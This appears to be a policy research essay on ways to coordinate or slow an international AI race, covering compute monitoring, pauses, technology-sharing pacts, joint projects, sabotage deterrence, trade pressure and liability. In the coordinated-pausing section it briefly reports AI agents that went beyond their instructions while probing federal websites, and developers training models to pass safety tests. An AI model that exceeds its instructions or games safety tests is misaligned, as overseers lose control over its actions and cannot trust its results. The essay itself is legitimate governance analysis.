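Forethought suggests that as compute accumulates, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but the risk of a mistaken strike seems far too high. In the earlier example, 11 of 12 initial alarms were false, and a system fast enough to catch a breakout lasting a few days would have little time for a second check.

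The "continue" messages look more promising on their own. Because they have to be renewed every day, the violator's chips stop if a government is undecided and waits, whereas indecision over sanctions or bombing lets the violation proceed. If the alarm proves false, the government can send the next message and the chips start again. False alarms would still cost money, and leaders would still face pressure to keep sending the messages. But leaders need much less courage for a reversible response than for destroying another country's data centres.

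### The day the pause ends

Even a pause that everyone observes is dangerous when it ends. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so after 36 months each country has 64 times as much compute and eight times the research capacity. Development that would have taken the leader 18 months at the start then takes 3.6 months. A secret head start of one month would therefore cover more than a quarter of the race, instead of a small part of it.

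Countries would therefore have a reason to restart slightly early. A known end date also gives a cheater less to lose, because the cheater gives up only the last few weeks of cooperation. Monitoring would have to intensify just as governments were preparing to dismantle it.

The safety gained during the pause also depends on what happens afterward. In the simulations, a 24-month joint pause lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other. If the second country goes on to finish its own development, the probability is 79%.

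Plan A would leave far more unused compute. According to Forethought, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would run about five times faster with each tenfold increase in compute. A year of progress could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

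A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps, such as waiting for experimental results, take time however many chips a developer has. This seems right, and it matters a great deal when the projected speed-up is very large. If such waiting took up just 5% of the year, the same progress would take at least 18 days. With Gan's milder assumption about the value of extra compute, the 2040 speed-up would be a hundredfold rather than about six-hundredfold. But a few weeks to respond would still be too little time for most of the monitoring and diplomacy described so far.

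An agreement could raise the permitted level of capability in steps, as Plan A intends, instead of setting a single restart date. Inspectors would stay in place throughout. Scher and colleagues would also wait for strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI before lifting a halt. Before each step, the parties could recalculate how quickly a cheater would advance and check that they could still detect cheating and respond in time. If they could not, they would have to improve monitoring or shut down some compute before going further.

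## Coordination by sharing technology, benefits or control

Monitoring deters a breakout by making it likely to fail. Other proposals would change what the parties stand to gain or lose, so weaker monitoring might be enough. In Gan's example, the chance of timely discovery has to reach (T − C)/(T − R), where T is the payoff from a successful breakout, C from joint restraint and R from a race. This is 32% when T is 3.2, C is 2.5 and R is 1.0. If the parties could raise the value of joint restraint to 2.8, an 18% chance would be enough, and each would also be willing to pay for more monitoring.

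### Older discoveries in exchange for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that promised not to build bombs gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a similar bargain between two states pursuing "transformative AI". This is a breakthrough an unknown number of discoveries away, and whoever reaches it first gains a lasting advantage. Ordinary discoveries along the way are also useful, but research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. The pact has four terms:

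1. The laggard stops its own research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. The leader keeps the breakthrough itself.
4. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the pact ends for good and the race resumes.

Under a technology-sharing pact, only the leader experiments, and it steadily supplies the laggard with technology. The laggard avoids paying for research, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. The pact can be self-enforcing because the laggard stays close enough that the leader can't ignore its threat to race.

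Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail because the leader's advantage would grow until the laggard no longer posed a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing shortly before the payments ended, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so the deal would fail from the first day. Payments can still work if discoveries come slowly.

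In one numerical example, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, which the states split equally once both have it. Winning instead of losing is worth 5 per period. With these values, both states accept the pact only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard refuses because it has too good a chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

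Even a laggard with no hope of winning would do research in this example. Each discovery earns it 0.45 per period indefinitely, which is worth about 8.6 today at the model's discount rate. A 40% chance of that is worth 3.4, more than the 1.25 it would lose through the research and the accidents it may cause. If ordinary discoveries were worth much less, a distant laggard would drop out on its own, and a large gap would be enough to prevent a race.

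The pact can depend on the leader having enough to lose. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1, the leader refuses to share, whatever the gap between it and its rival, because it no longer fears losing enough to give anything away.

They also test the pact with one side unable to monitor the other. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot make much use of the results without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. The laggard gains from cheating for some values of the inputs but prefers the free technology for others, for example when the breakthrough is probably far off. In another version, the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one discovery on each fixed date. That can also work, but after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to share,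 and the pact collapses even though nobody cheated.

Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be perfect, though Stafford and Trager accept that states would often need to detect large-scale cheating. Today, states would probably need more monitoring than that. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect automated AI research by 2028, so it is doubtful that a breakthrough is distant.

The main objection is that shared technology could help the laggard break out. The nuclear record is mixed. Some studies found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. Stafford and Trager respond that, in one of those studies, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, although states without such ambitions may have been more willing to sign. They also note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while about 40 could build them.

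The objection is stronger for AI, because a better training method can improve both a customer-service model and a forbidden one. The leader could let the laggard use its finished models while keeping its training methods secret. But the leader could then cut off access once the laggard had fallen far enough behind. Paying in money has the same problem. Sharing safety methods looks less risky and would fit well with the matched safety research described earlier.

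### Pausing together after a failed test

Technology sharing needs a leader and a laggard, whereas coordinated pausing treats all developers alike. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps, some of which had a partial counterpart in 2026:

1. **Testing.** Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. Developers and outside evaluators already do this.
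2. **Individual pause.** A developer whose model fails stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research. OpenAI has paused training twice, but after incidents, not failed tests. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the second, in September, after OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites.
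3. **Coordinated pause.** Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. No such arrangement is known to exist. Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* later proposed common protocols for reporting incidents, which could cover the notification but not the pause.
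4. **Investigation.** The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside oversight. OpenAI said it would add safeguards during its September pause.
5. **Resumption.** Work restarts once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause. OpenAI's condition in September was its own confidence in the new safeguards.

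OpenAI has since proposed something closer to the fifth step. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing.

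A developer that finds a danger and stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason to play down a bad result. A coordinated pause changes this incentive because the rivals stop too and the developer keeps its place.

The drawback is that developers would pause more often. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing a test in a given year. A developer that paused only for its own failures would pause in 10% of years, but under the joint scheme it would pause in 41%.

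Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to coordinate pauses among AI developers: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor for all of them, and a legal requirement. They favour the auditor in the near term and a legal requirement eventually. An auditor might reduce the antitrust risk, since the developers would not have to negotiate with one another. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organisation that could do the auditor's job, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. METR now has some access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but no authority to make either pause when the other's model fails.

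Whoever runs the scheme has to check that developers test every frontier model, that they deploy the same models they submitted, and that everyone stops. Checking that they have stopped requires much the same compute monitoring as any other pause.

Developers could also abuse the scheme by training models to pass the tests or by using a pause strategically. A pause would give a laggard time to catch up, and a leader could use one to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions secret, making the testing process transparent and protecting whistleblowers. Those measures would help, but an auditor would still need good judgment about borderline results.

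They are less convincing on the worry that China would catch up during an American pause. They expected pauses to be too short to matter, export controls to restrict China's chips, and Chinese companies to have less interest in frontier models. The last expectation has held up poorly, since DeepSeek matched a leading American open-weight model a little over a year later. Even a short pause also matters if the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind.

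### Promising to help the leader

A developer that is behind could also stop competing and join the leading project. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

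Such a promise could make a close race much safer. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a known rival close behind ran a 90% risk of disaster. If the rival joined the leader, the leader could choose full safety and the risk in the model would fall to zero.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer about the company's restructuring, describes it as still binding. But Altman's *Our principles* (2026) leaves it out, as Euronews (2026) pointed out in April. OpenAI says there only that it expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company seems to have stopped emphasising the promise without formally withdrawing it. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a similar clause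 at the start of 2025, according to the resolution of a forecasting question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses*.

The trigger may also fail when it is needed most. If three developers each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years, there is a 66% chance that at least one will, but no single developer has a better-than-even chance. OpenAI would also have to decide whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough when a positive decision would require OpenAI to give up the most.

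Agreeing on the terms in advance could make the promise more credible. A neutral evaluator could judge whether a developer had met the trigger, and the developer that gave up could receive a stake in the leader's project. The evaluator would need detailed evidence of each developer's capability and safety, and the leader would need proof that its rival had stopped. The evaluator should probably reveal only whether the trigger had been met, because more detail could encourage recklessness in a close race.

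### One project instead of several

In a joint international project, governments would combine their money, chips and researchers, build frontier AI in shared facilities, vote on each major step and divide the benefits. Members would also have to limit frontier development outside the project. No member would lose to another. Because researchers from each country would work together, they could continuously monitor what their colleagues were doing.

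William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested in 2025 that such a project could follow the model of Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to build a global communications satellite system. Members' votes depended on how much they invested. The United States began with 61% of the vote, but for important decisions it needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5%. Its share later fell below half as more countries joined.

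That arrangement persuaded many countries to join without requiring the United States to give up its lead. But it gave the partners little power. The United States could veto any important decision, and its partners could block an American proposal only if those holding more than two-thirds of the remaining votes opposed it. In an AI project, unlike in Intelsat, whoever physically controls a sufficiently capable system might also be able to ignore the votes.

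This risk of concentrating power is the main objection to a joint project. In a 2024 piece with Tom Davidson, Hadshar herself tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI efforts into one would probably be a bad idea, largely for this reason. In its November post, OpenAI likewise counts competition as a safeguard against concentrated power.

Whether several projects are safer than one depends on how well the others could stop a project that tried to seize power. If each project has a 5% chance of falling under the control of people who would use it to seize power, the risk with one project is 5%, and with four there is a 19% chance that at least one group will try. Four projects are safer only if the others would stop roughly three-quarters of such attempts. They might do so if the projects were closely matched, but probably not if one had a decisive lead.

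Supporters of a joint project can reply that its members could put the data centres in several countries and split the keys to the model weights so that no government could run the system alone. These safeguards seem necessary, but they would have to survive pressure from the strongest member.

A joint project also does not constrain rivals that stay out. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat at first and helped found a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An American-led AI project without China could similarly leave the most important race unaffected. If China did join, monitors would still have to look for covert projects outside the joint one, perhaps more urgently, because every member's researchers would go home knowing how to build the system.

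### Guaranteeing the loser a share

Rivals could keep their projects separate and agree in advance to share the benefits. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit to giving away a large share of any extraordinarily high profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. The clause would reduce what the winner keeps, but it would compensate a losing competitor only if that competitor were a recipient.

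Gan's payoffs can show what a share for the loser would do. A successful breakout wins strategic control, worth 4, with a probability of 80% that the violator survives to enjoy it. Suppose the winner must hand a share s of that value to the loser. Then

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4(1 − s)) − 0.8 = 3.2 − 3.2s

S = 0.8 × (1 + 4s) − 0.2 = 0.6 + 3.2s,

where S is the payoff from waiting while the rival advances. Joint restraint remains worth 2.5 and a race 1.0, because each country already expects half of the control on average.

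| Loser's share | Payoff from a successful breakout | Payoff from waiting | Chance of timely discovery needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.20 | 0.60 | 32% |
| 5% | 3.04 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 10% | 2.88 | 0.92 | 20% |
| 15% | 2.72 | 1.08 | No chance is high enough |
| 25% | 2.40 | 1.40 | None |

A 10% share cuts the chance of discovery needed to deter a breakout by more than a third. At 15%, however, the arrangement backfires, because a country that discovers a breakout would rather collect its share than respond by racing. Its rival knows this and still gains more from a breakout than from restraint. The same problem arises with any share between 12.5% and about 22%, unless the countries have another credible punishment, such as sanctions.

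With a larger share, restraint is each country's best choice whatever the other does, leaving aside the cost of monitoring. Both countries racing would then no longer be an equilibrium, which monitoring alone could not achieve.

A country powerful enough to win control could refuse to hand over the share it promised. If a country is sure that nobody can force it to share, the promise does not reduce its temptation to cheat. If both countries think there is a 40% chance that the winner will keep the promise, a promised share of 25% is worth only 10%, and they still need the monitoring in the third row.

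It would help if the loser of the race already owned a share of the winner. Google, for example, held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, so it would have gained something if Anthropic had won. Courts can usually protect such a stake, although regulators may object when competitors own parts of one another. Google's stake has not obviously slowed either company down, perhaps because 14% of Anthropic is worth much less to Google than winning.

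Benefit sharing looks more promising for companies than for governments, because states have no comparable court and cannot divide military superiority as easily as profits. States could still exchange some assets beforehand, such as chips located on each other's territory. For both companies and states, auditors would have to trace the gains, since a winner could hide them or use its AI internally without reporting a profit.

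| Mechanism | Payoff it changes | Monitoring still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology sharing | Makes restraint more valuable to the laggard and secures the leader's first place | Detection of large secret research projects, and some check that the leader is sharing |
| Coordinated pausing | Reduces the cost of stopping after a failed test | Honest tests, a match between tested and deployed models, and proof that every developer has paused |
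| Assist clause | Gives the runner-up a part in the leader's success and lets the leader slow down | A trusted judgment of capability and safety, and proof that the runner-up has stopped |
| Joint project | Replaces a single winner's prize with shares for all members | A search for covert projects outside, and checks on who controls the system inside |
| Guaranteed share for the loser | Makes winning less valuable and losing less costly | Audits of the winner's gains, and detection of breakouts unless the share is large and certain |

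## Coordination by pressure, law and unilateral advantage

Sharing technology or profits makes restraint more attractive. Governments can also make racing less attractive by threatening a rival's data centres or trade, or by putting their own companies under the same law. A country far enough ahead might slow down alone. These approaches need less cooperation from the rival than a treaty does, but they still require monitoring, and in several cases what has to be monitored is harder to observe than compliance with a compute cap.

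### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to building superintelligence would have reason to stop it, because the rival might gain a decisive advantage or lose control of what it built. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage an attempt at dominance, none will make one.

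The sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder that includes cyberattacks and the poisoning of models, and in extreme cases the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat rests on three premises:

1. **A visible trigger.** Rivals can tell that a project has become a bid for dominance while there is still time to stop it.
2. **A credible strike.** They are able to stop it and would be willing to.
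3. **Controlled escalation.** The target does not respond by starting a war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recognised that these conditions must be maintained. They recommended that states announce their escalation ladders clearly, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into those centres.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. An AI project that went into hiding after an attack would likewise be harder to monitor.

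The mild steps may also disappear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. This is a problem because AI companies have good reasons to improve their security anyway, and every improvement that protects a model's weights from theft probably also makes the model harder to sabotage quietly.

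In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller raises a further problem with covert attacks. If the target cannot tell who attacked it, it cannot credibly threaten to punish the attacker. That might keep a conflict small. But large training runs also fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a nervous government could mistake a failure for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent rival.

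### No signal as clear as a missile launch

Nuclear deterrence has an unusually clear trigger, because radar can detect missiles in flight and each side knows that the other has it. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic asks readers to imagine that the only sign of a launch was a panel of experts, who often disagree, agreeing that one had probably happened. AI is closer to that situation, because data centres look much the same from outside whatever their chips are doing.

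A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival gained dominance, a strike would prevent this 80% of the time, and the resulting conflict would cost the state 20. If q is its confidence that the bid is real, striking pays when

q × 0.8 × 100 > 20,

so the state must be more than 25% sure. If the conflict would cost 60, it must be more than 75% sure. In the earlier example of false alarms, a first alarm was right about 8% of the time, and a second, independent test raised that to 89%. The state should hold back after the first alarm and strike after the second, whichever cost applies. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs good evidence and time to check it, much as a treaty does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise makes stability depend on each side having enough visibility as well as enough capacity for sabotage.

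States might be reluctant to provide that visibility. Without a treaty, the rival has promised nothing in return, and detailed knowledge of a data centre helps a rival plan an attack on it. With no agreed limit, states would also have to decide for themselves when ordinary progress had turned into a bid for dominance.

Whether a strike is worthwhile also depends on how much a state would lose by falling behind. James Fearon, another contributor to the same collection, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If falling behind would mean a loss of only 20 instead of 100, a strike that brings a loss of 20 and sometimes fails is never worthwhile. MAIM would then be a weaker deterrent, though there would also be less need for one. Mueller would reply that leaders act on what they believe, and a government that wrongly feared losing its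 nuclear deterrent might still strike.

### Making data centres vulnerable on purpose

MAIM assumes that data centres are already vulnerable. Under Plan A, as *AI 2040* puts it, the world "intentionally enters" the mutually assured compute destruction described earlier. Inspectors and published research would give the United States and China much better evidence than spies alone could. Plan A depends on data centres being vulnerable, but Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

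Better evidence does not settle what counts as a violation. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think it is fine, their American counterparts want a ban, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until they agree to ban it. The critic objected that a country would want to know how such disputes would be settled before it exposed its economy to destruction. Kokotajlo replied that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without a formal procedure, and invited better proposals.

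His reply is convincing about transparency, which would help under any procedure, but less so about the vulnerability, because a new and very destructive threat is more dangerous when nobody has agreed on what would trigger it. The threat could also serve other purposes. As the critic notes, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain if both sides' compute were destroyed, even when nobody had cheated.

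Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation prevents the first attack in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it discourages enforcement.

Each side would also have to keep checking that its threat still worked. A cheater might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips or prepare troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests banning a country's forces from the area around its own data centres, which monitors would then also have to watch. A third power would make this harder. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of Europe's compute alone. The United States would have to rely on China to help enforce the deal, even if China was cheating together with Europe.

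### Pressure through chips and trade

Economic pressure is less destructive and easier to reverse. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. The threat could cover the supply of advanced chips or trade more widely.

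In Gan's example, a country compares restraint with an open race worth 1.0. If throttling lowered that value to 0.7 for China without making the United States worse off, the chance of timely discovery needed to deter China would fall from 32% to 28%. With the other inputs unchanged, monitoring could then sustain restraint until about month 23 instead of month 18.9.

Too much pressure on China would undermine the deal. In the same example, China gets 0.6 if it waits while the United States advances. If throttling made a race worth less than 0.6 to China, it would no longer answer an American breakout by racing, and the United States could cheat without setting off a race. China would then be accepting the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. The pressure would have to make a deal attractive to China while leaving it willing to race if the United States cheated.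 An agreement could help by suspending the threat of throttling for as long as China complied.

The threat also has to be believable. In October 2025, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff unless China withdrew new export controls on rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. According to *It's Time for Avalanche Decoupling* (Freymann, 2025), China held firm, markets fell and the administration began to back down. Freymann argues that repeated scares followed by hasty truces are destroying American credibility, and that the United States depends on China for too many essential products to cut trade all at once.

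American law also limits the use of tariffs as pressure. CSIS's *EST Rapid Roundup* discusses a six-to-three Supreme Court ruling that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs does not authorise tariffs. The administration turned to another law, which allows a tariff of up to 15%. That tariff can last only 150 days unless Congress extends it, so Chinese officials could wait for it to expire.

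Export controls on chips have a firmer legal basis, but the US government has used them inconsistently. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). These decisions give China some reason to think that the government will eventually lift a restriction if it can be paid to do so. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, still describes American policy as divided between deal-making and strict enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either.

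Selling chips also uses up leverage, because the US can't withhold chips that have already been delivered. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. But refusing all sales leaves the US with no sales to threaten to cut off, and gives China more reason to make its own chips. The article instead proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of Chinese ones, to preserve a fixed American advantage. Officials would need good estimates of what Chinese factories can make, and would have to track smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, so this policy needs much of the chip tracking that a treaty would.

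An article published by the CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, favours maximum pressure alongside narrow talks, partly because it sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust AI safety commitments. If that is right, monitoring becomes more important, since a government that signs under pressure may look for ways to cheat. Pressure could get China to negotiate, but it would not show whether China kept its promises.

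Restricting access to markets can be a milder form of pressure. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies that refused could lose lucrative customers. Monitors could confirm that a marked system was military without studying it closely, but they would still have to look for military systems that lacked the mark.

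### How long a leader can slow down alone

If a country has a large enough lead, it may be able to slow down without any agreement. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader through publications, staff, leaks and imitation. If the leader stops, and the follower's own research speed stays constant, the follower catches up after

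T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Here G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Because diffusion fades as the gap closes, a lead of 6 months can give the leader 12 months of safety.

Halving diffusion would lengthen those 12 months to about 16 in this simple version. In the full model, where the follower's compute also grows, the gain is 2.9 months.

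| Change to the follower | Months to catch up | Global risk of catastrophe if the leader pauses as long as it can stay ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24% |
| Its own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 | 18% |

The first two changes represent chip controls and the third represents better protection of secrets. The table seems to favour secrecy, but Gan does not assign a cost to any of these changes, and halving leaks may be much harder than slowing a rival's chip purchases. The result also depends on diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan inferred this share from an assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. If China relied more on its own research, chip controls would matter more.

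Secrecy also conflicts with some of the other proposals. Plan A would publish nearly all frontier research, which makes cheating easier to notice but increases diffusion. If the deal collapsed, a leader that had published its methods would have less time to slow down alone.

The leader need not stop completely. In the model, the leader normally devotes half its compute to making AI more capable. If it devoted only about 0.9%, the follower would never overtake it, but the lead would eventually shrink to almost nothing, leaving no time to respond to a surprise. At 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

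To use its lead safely, a country has to know how large the lead is. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread Chinese capabilities. The comparison with exaggerated estimates of the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s is apt, but reconnaissance eventually showed how few missiles there were, and satellites cannot show how good a company's unreleased model is. If the leader planned a one-year pause and a rival six months behind turned out to have as much compute, the rival would overtake it before the pause was half over.

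### When safety at home raises the risk abroad

Slowing down unilaterally can increase the danger even if the leader never loses its lead. Gan compares several rules a country might impose on its own developers. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the estimated chance of catastrophe each month below a fixed level. A model lag requires developers to do their research with AI systems that are some months old.

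| Rule in the leading country | Leader's own risk, ignoring the rival | Global risk while the rival races | Part of the global risk from the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 80% | 13 points |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 47 points |
| Model lag | 68% | 87% | 36 points |

The reversal happens because the ceiling takes effect late. Early models are not very dangerous, so the ceiling hardly slows the leader until its AI is already very capable. The leader then spends many months close to the finish, and the follower, which has no ceiling, almost catches up. Two highly capable and dangerous projects then exist for a long time, and the follower has learned about safety only half as fast.

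A rule that spreads the delay more evenly does much better. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%, which is still higher than the 29% from the longest unilateral pause with continued safety research.

Much of this depends on whether the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Gan assumes in the main version that it does, so delaying the leader also delays the end of that danger. If the follower instead carries on to the end, the risk is about 99% with or without the ceiling, and 86% with the 5% rule. In the model, the follower also never reacts to the leader's restraint, whereas a real government might slow down too, or see a chance to catch up. The starting risk of 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario.

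The result gives a government that adopts a risk ceiling a strong reason to watch foreign projects and to seek matching restraint before the ceiling starts to bind. It doesn't show that domestic safety rules are harmful in general.

### Licensing, liability and insurance

Domestic law can at least stop a race between companies in the same country. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. On average, the experts put the chance that competition between developers would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% within five years if governments and companies took no further measures. With pragmatic measures, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. These are opinions about an unprecedented danger, but they suggest that many experts think ordinary regulation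 could help a good deal.

Under a licensing law, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. A government can impose large penalties for cheating, so it needs less monitoring than rivals do. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by secretly breaking a rule, but would lose $100 billion if it were caught and its licence were withdrawn. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%, compared with 32% in Gan's example. This assumes the government would withdraw the licence of a company it might regard as a national asset.

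The regulator still has to know who is training what, so it again needs chip registers and reports from cloud companies. It may also want people on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and some bills before Congress would do something similar at AI companies. Speed is a harder problem. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI, and a licensing office with slow procedures could be testing for last year's dangers.

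Liability requires less foresight from regulators because it makes companies pay for the harm they cause. It works poorly for the largest disasters, however, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose skipping a safety measure saves a company $1 billion and adds one percentage point to the chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a company that had to pay in full would not skip the measure. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its expected payment is only $0.5 billion, so skipping the measure is profitable. A severe enough disaster would also leave no courts to enforce liability.

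Compulsory insurance reduces this gap. If the company had to carry $200 billion of cover and its insurer noticed the missing measure, the premium should rise by about $2 billion. The insurer would have to look inside the company to notice, so it would become a private monitor with money at stake. But insurers probably wouldn't offer that much cover for a risk with no history. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have turned into uninsurable disasters. This would give companies a reason to prevent such disasters if near misses came to light, but it would also give them a reason to hide near misses.

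American nuclear power shows how shared liability can lead competitors to monitor one another. Each plant's owner has to buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners founded an institute that inspects their plants, and the industry's mutual insurer makes membership a condition of cover. AI companies that had to pay for one another's accidents would have a similar reason to want their competitors inspected. For the antitrust reasons described earlier, they would need legal protection to organise this jointly. The arrangement would not cover Chinese developers.

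### The case for going faster

Kreps rejects the assumption behind all these mechanisms that a slower race is safer. She thinks a long period of guessing at rivals' capabilities is more dangerous than a quick, transparent race. She also thinks AGI, once it exists, could help governments forecast how a crisis might escalate and how a rival would interpret their actions. She imagines governments and companies building separate simulation systems that follow shared rules for testing and reporting.

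Shortening a dangerous period reduces the total danger if the danger per year stays the same. With a 2% chance of a serious crisis each year, the chance is 33% over 20 years and 18% over 10. But if going twice as fast also doubles the yearly chance to 4%, the chance over 10 years is 34%, about the same as over the original 20 years. Miles Brundage gives reasons to expect the yearly chance to rise. In 2025 he noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers often had only days or weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

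Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If AI research becomes automated around 2028, as leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect, the ambiguous period is already short, and acceleration can shorten it only a little more.

Her main historical example is also weaker than it looks. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the United States had the bomb by 1945 and the Soviet Union by 1949, so most of these crises came after both sides had it. The Cuban missile crisis came a year after the United States learned how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The arrival of the weapon and better information about it were not enough to prevent a dangerous confrontation.

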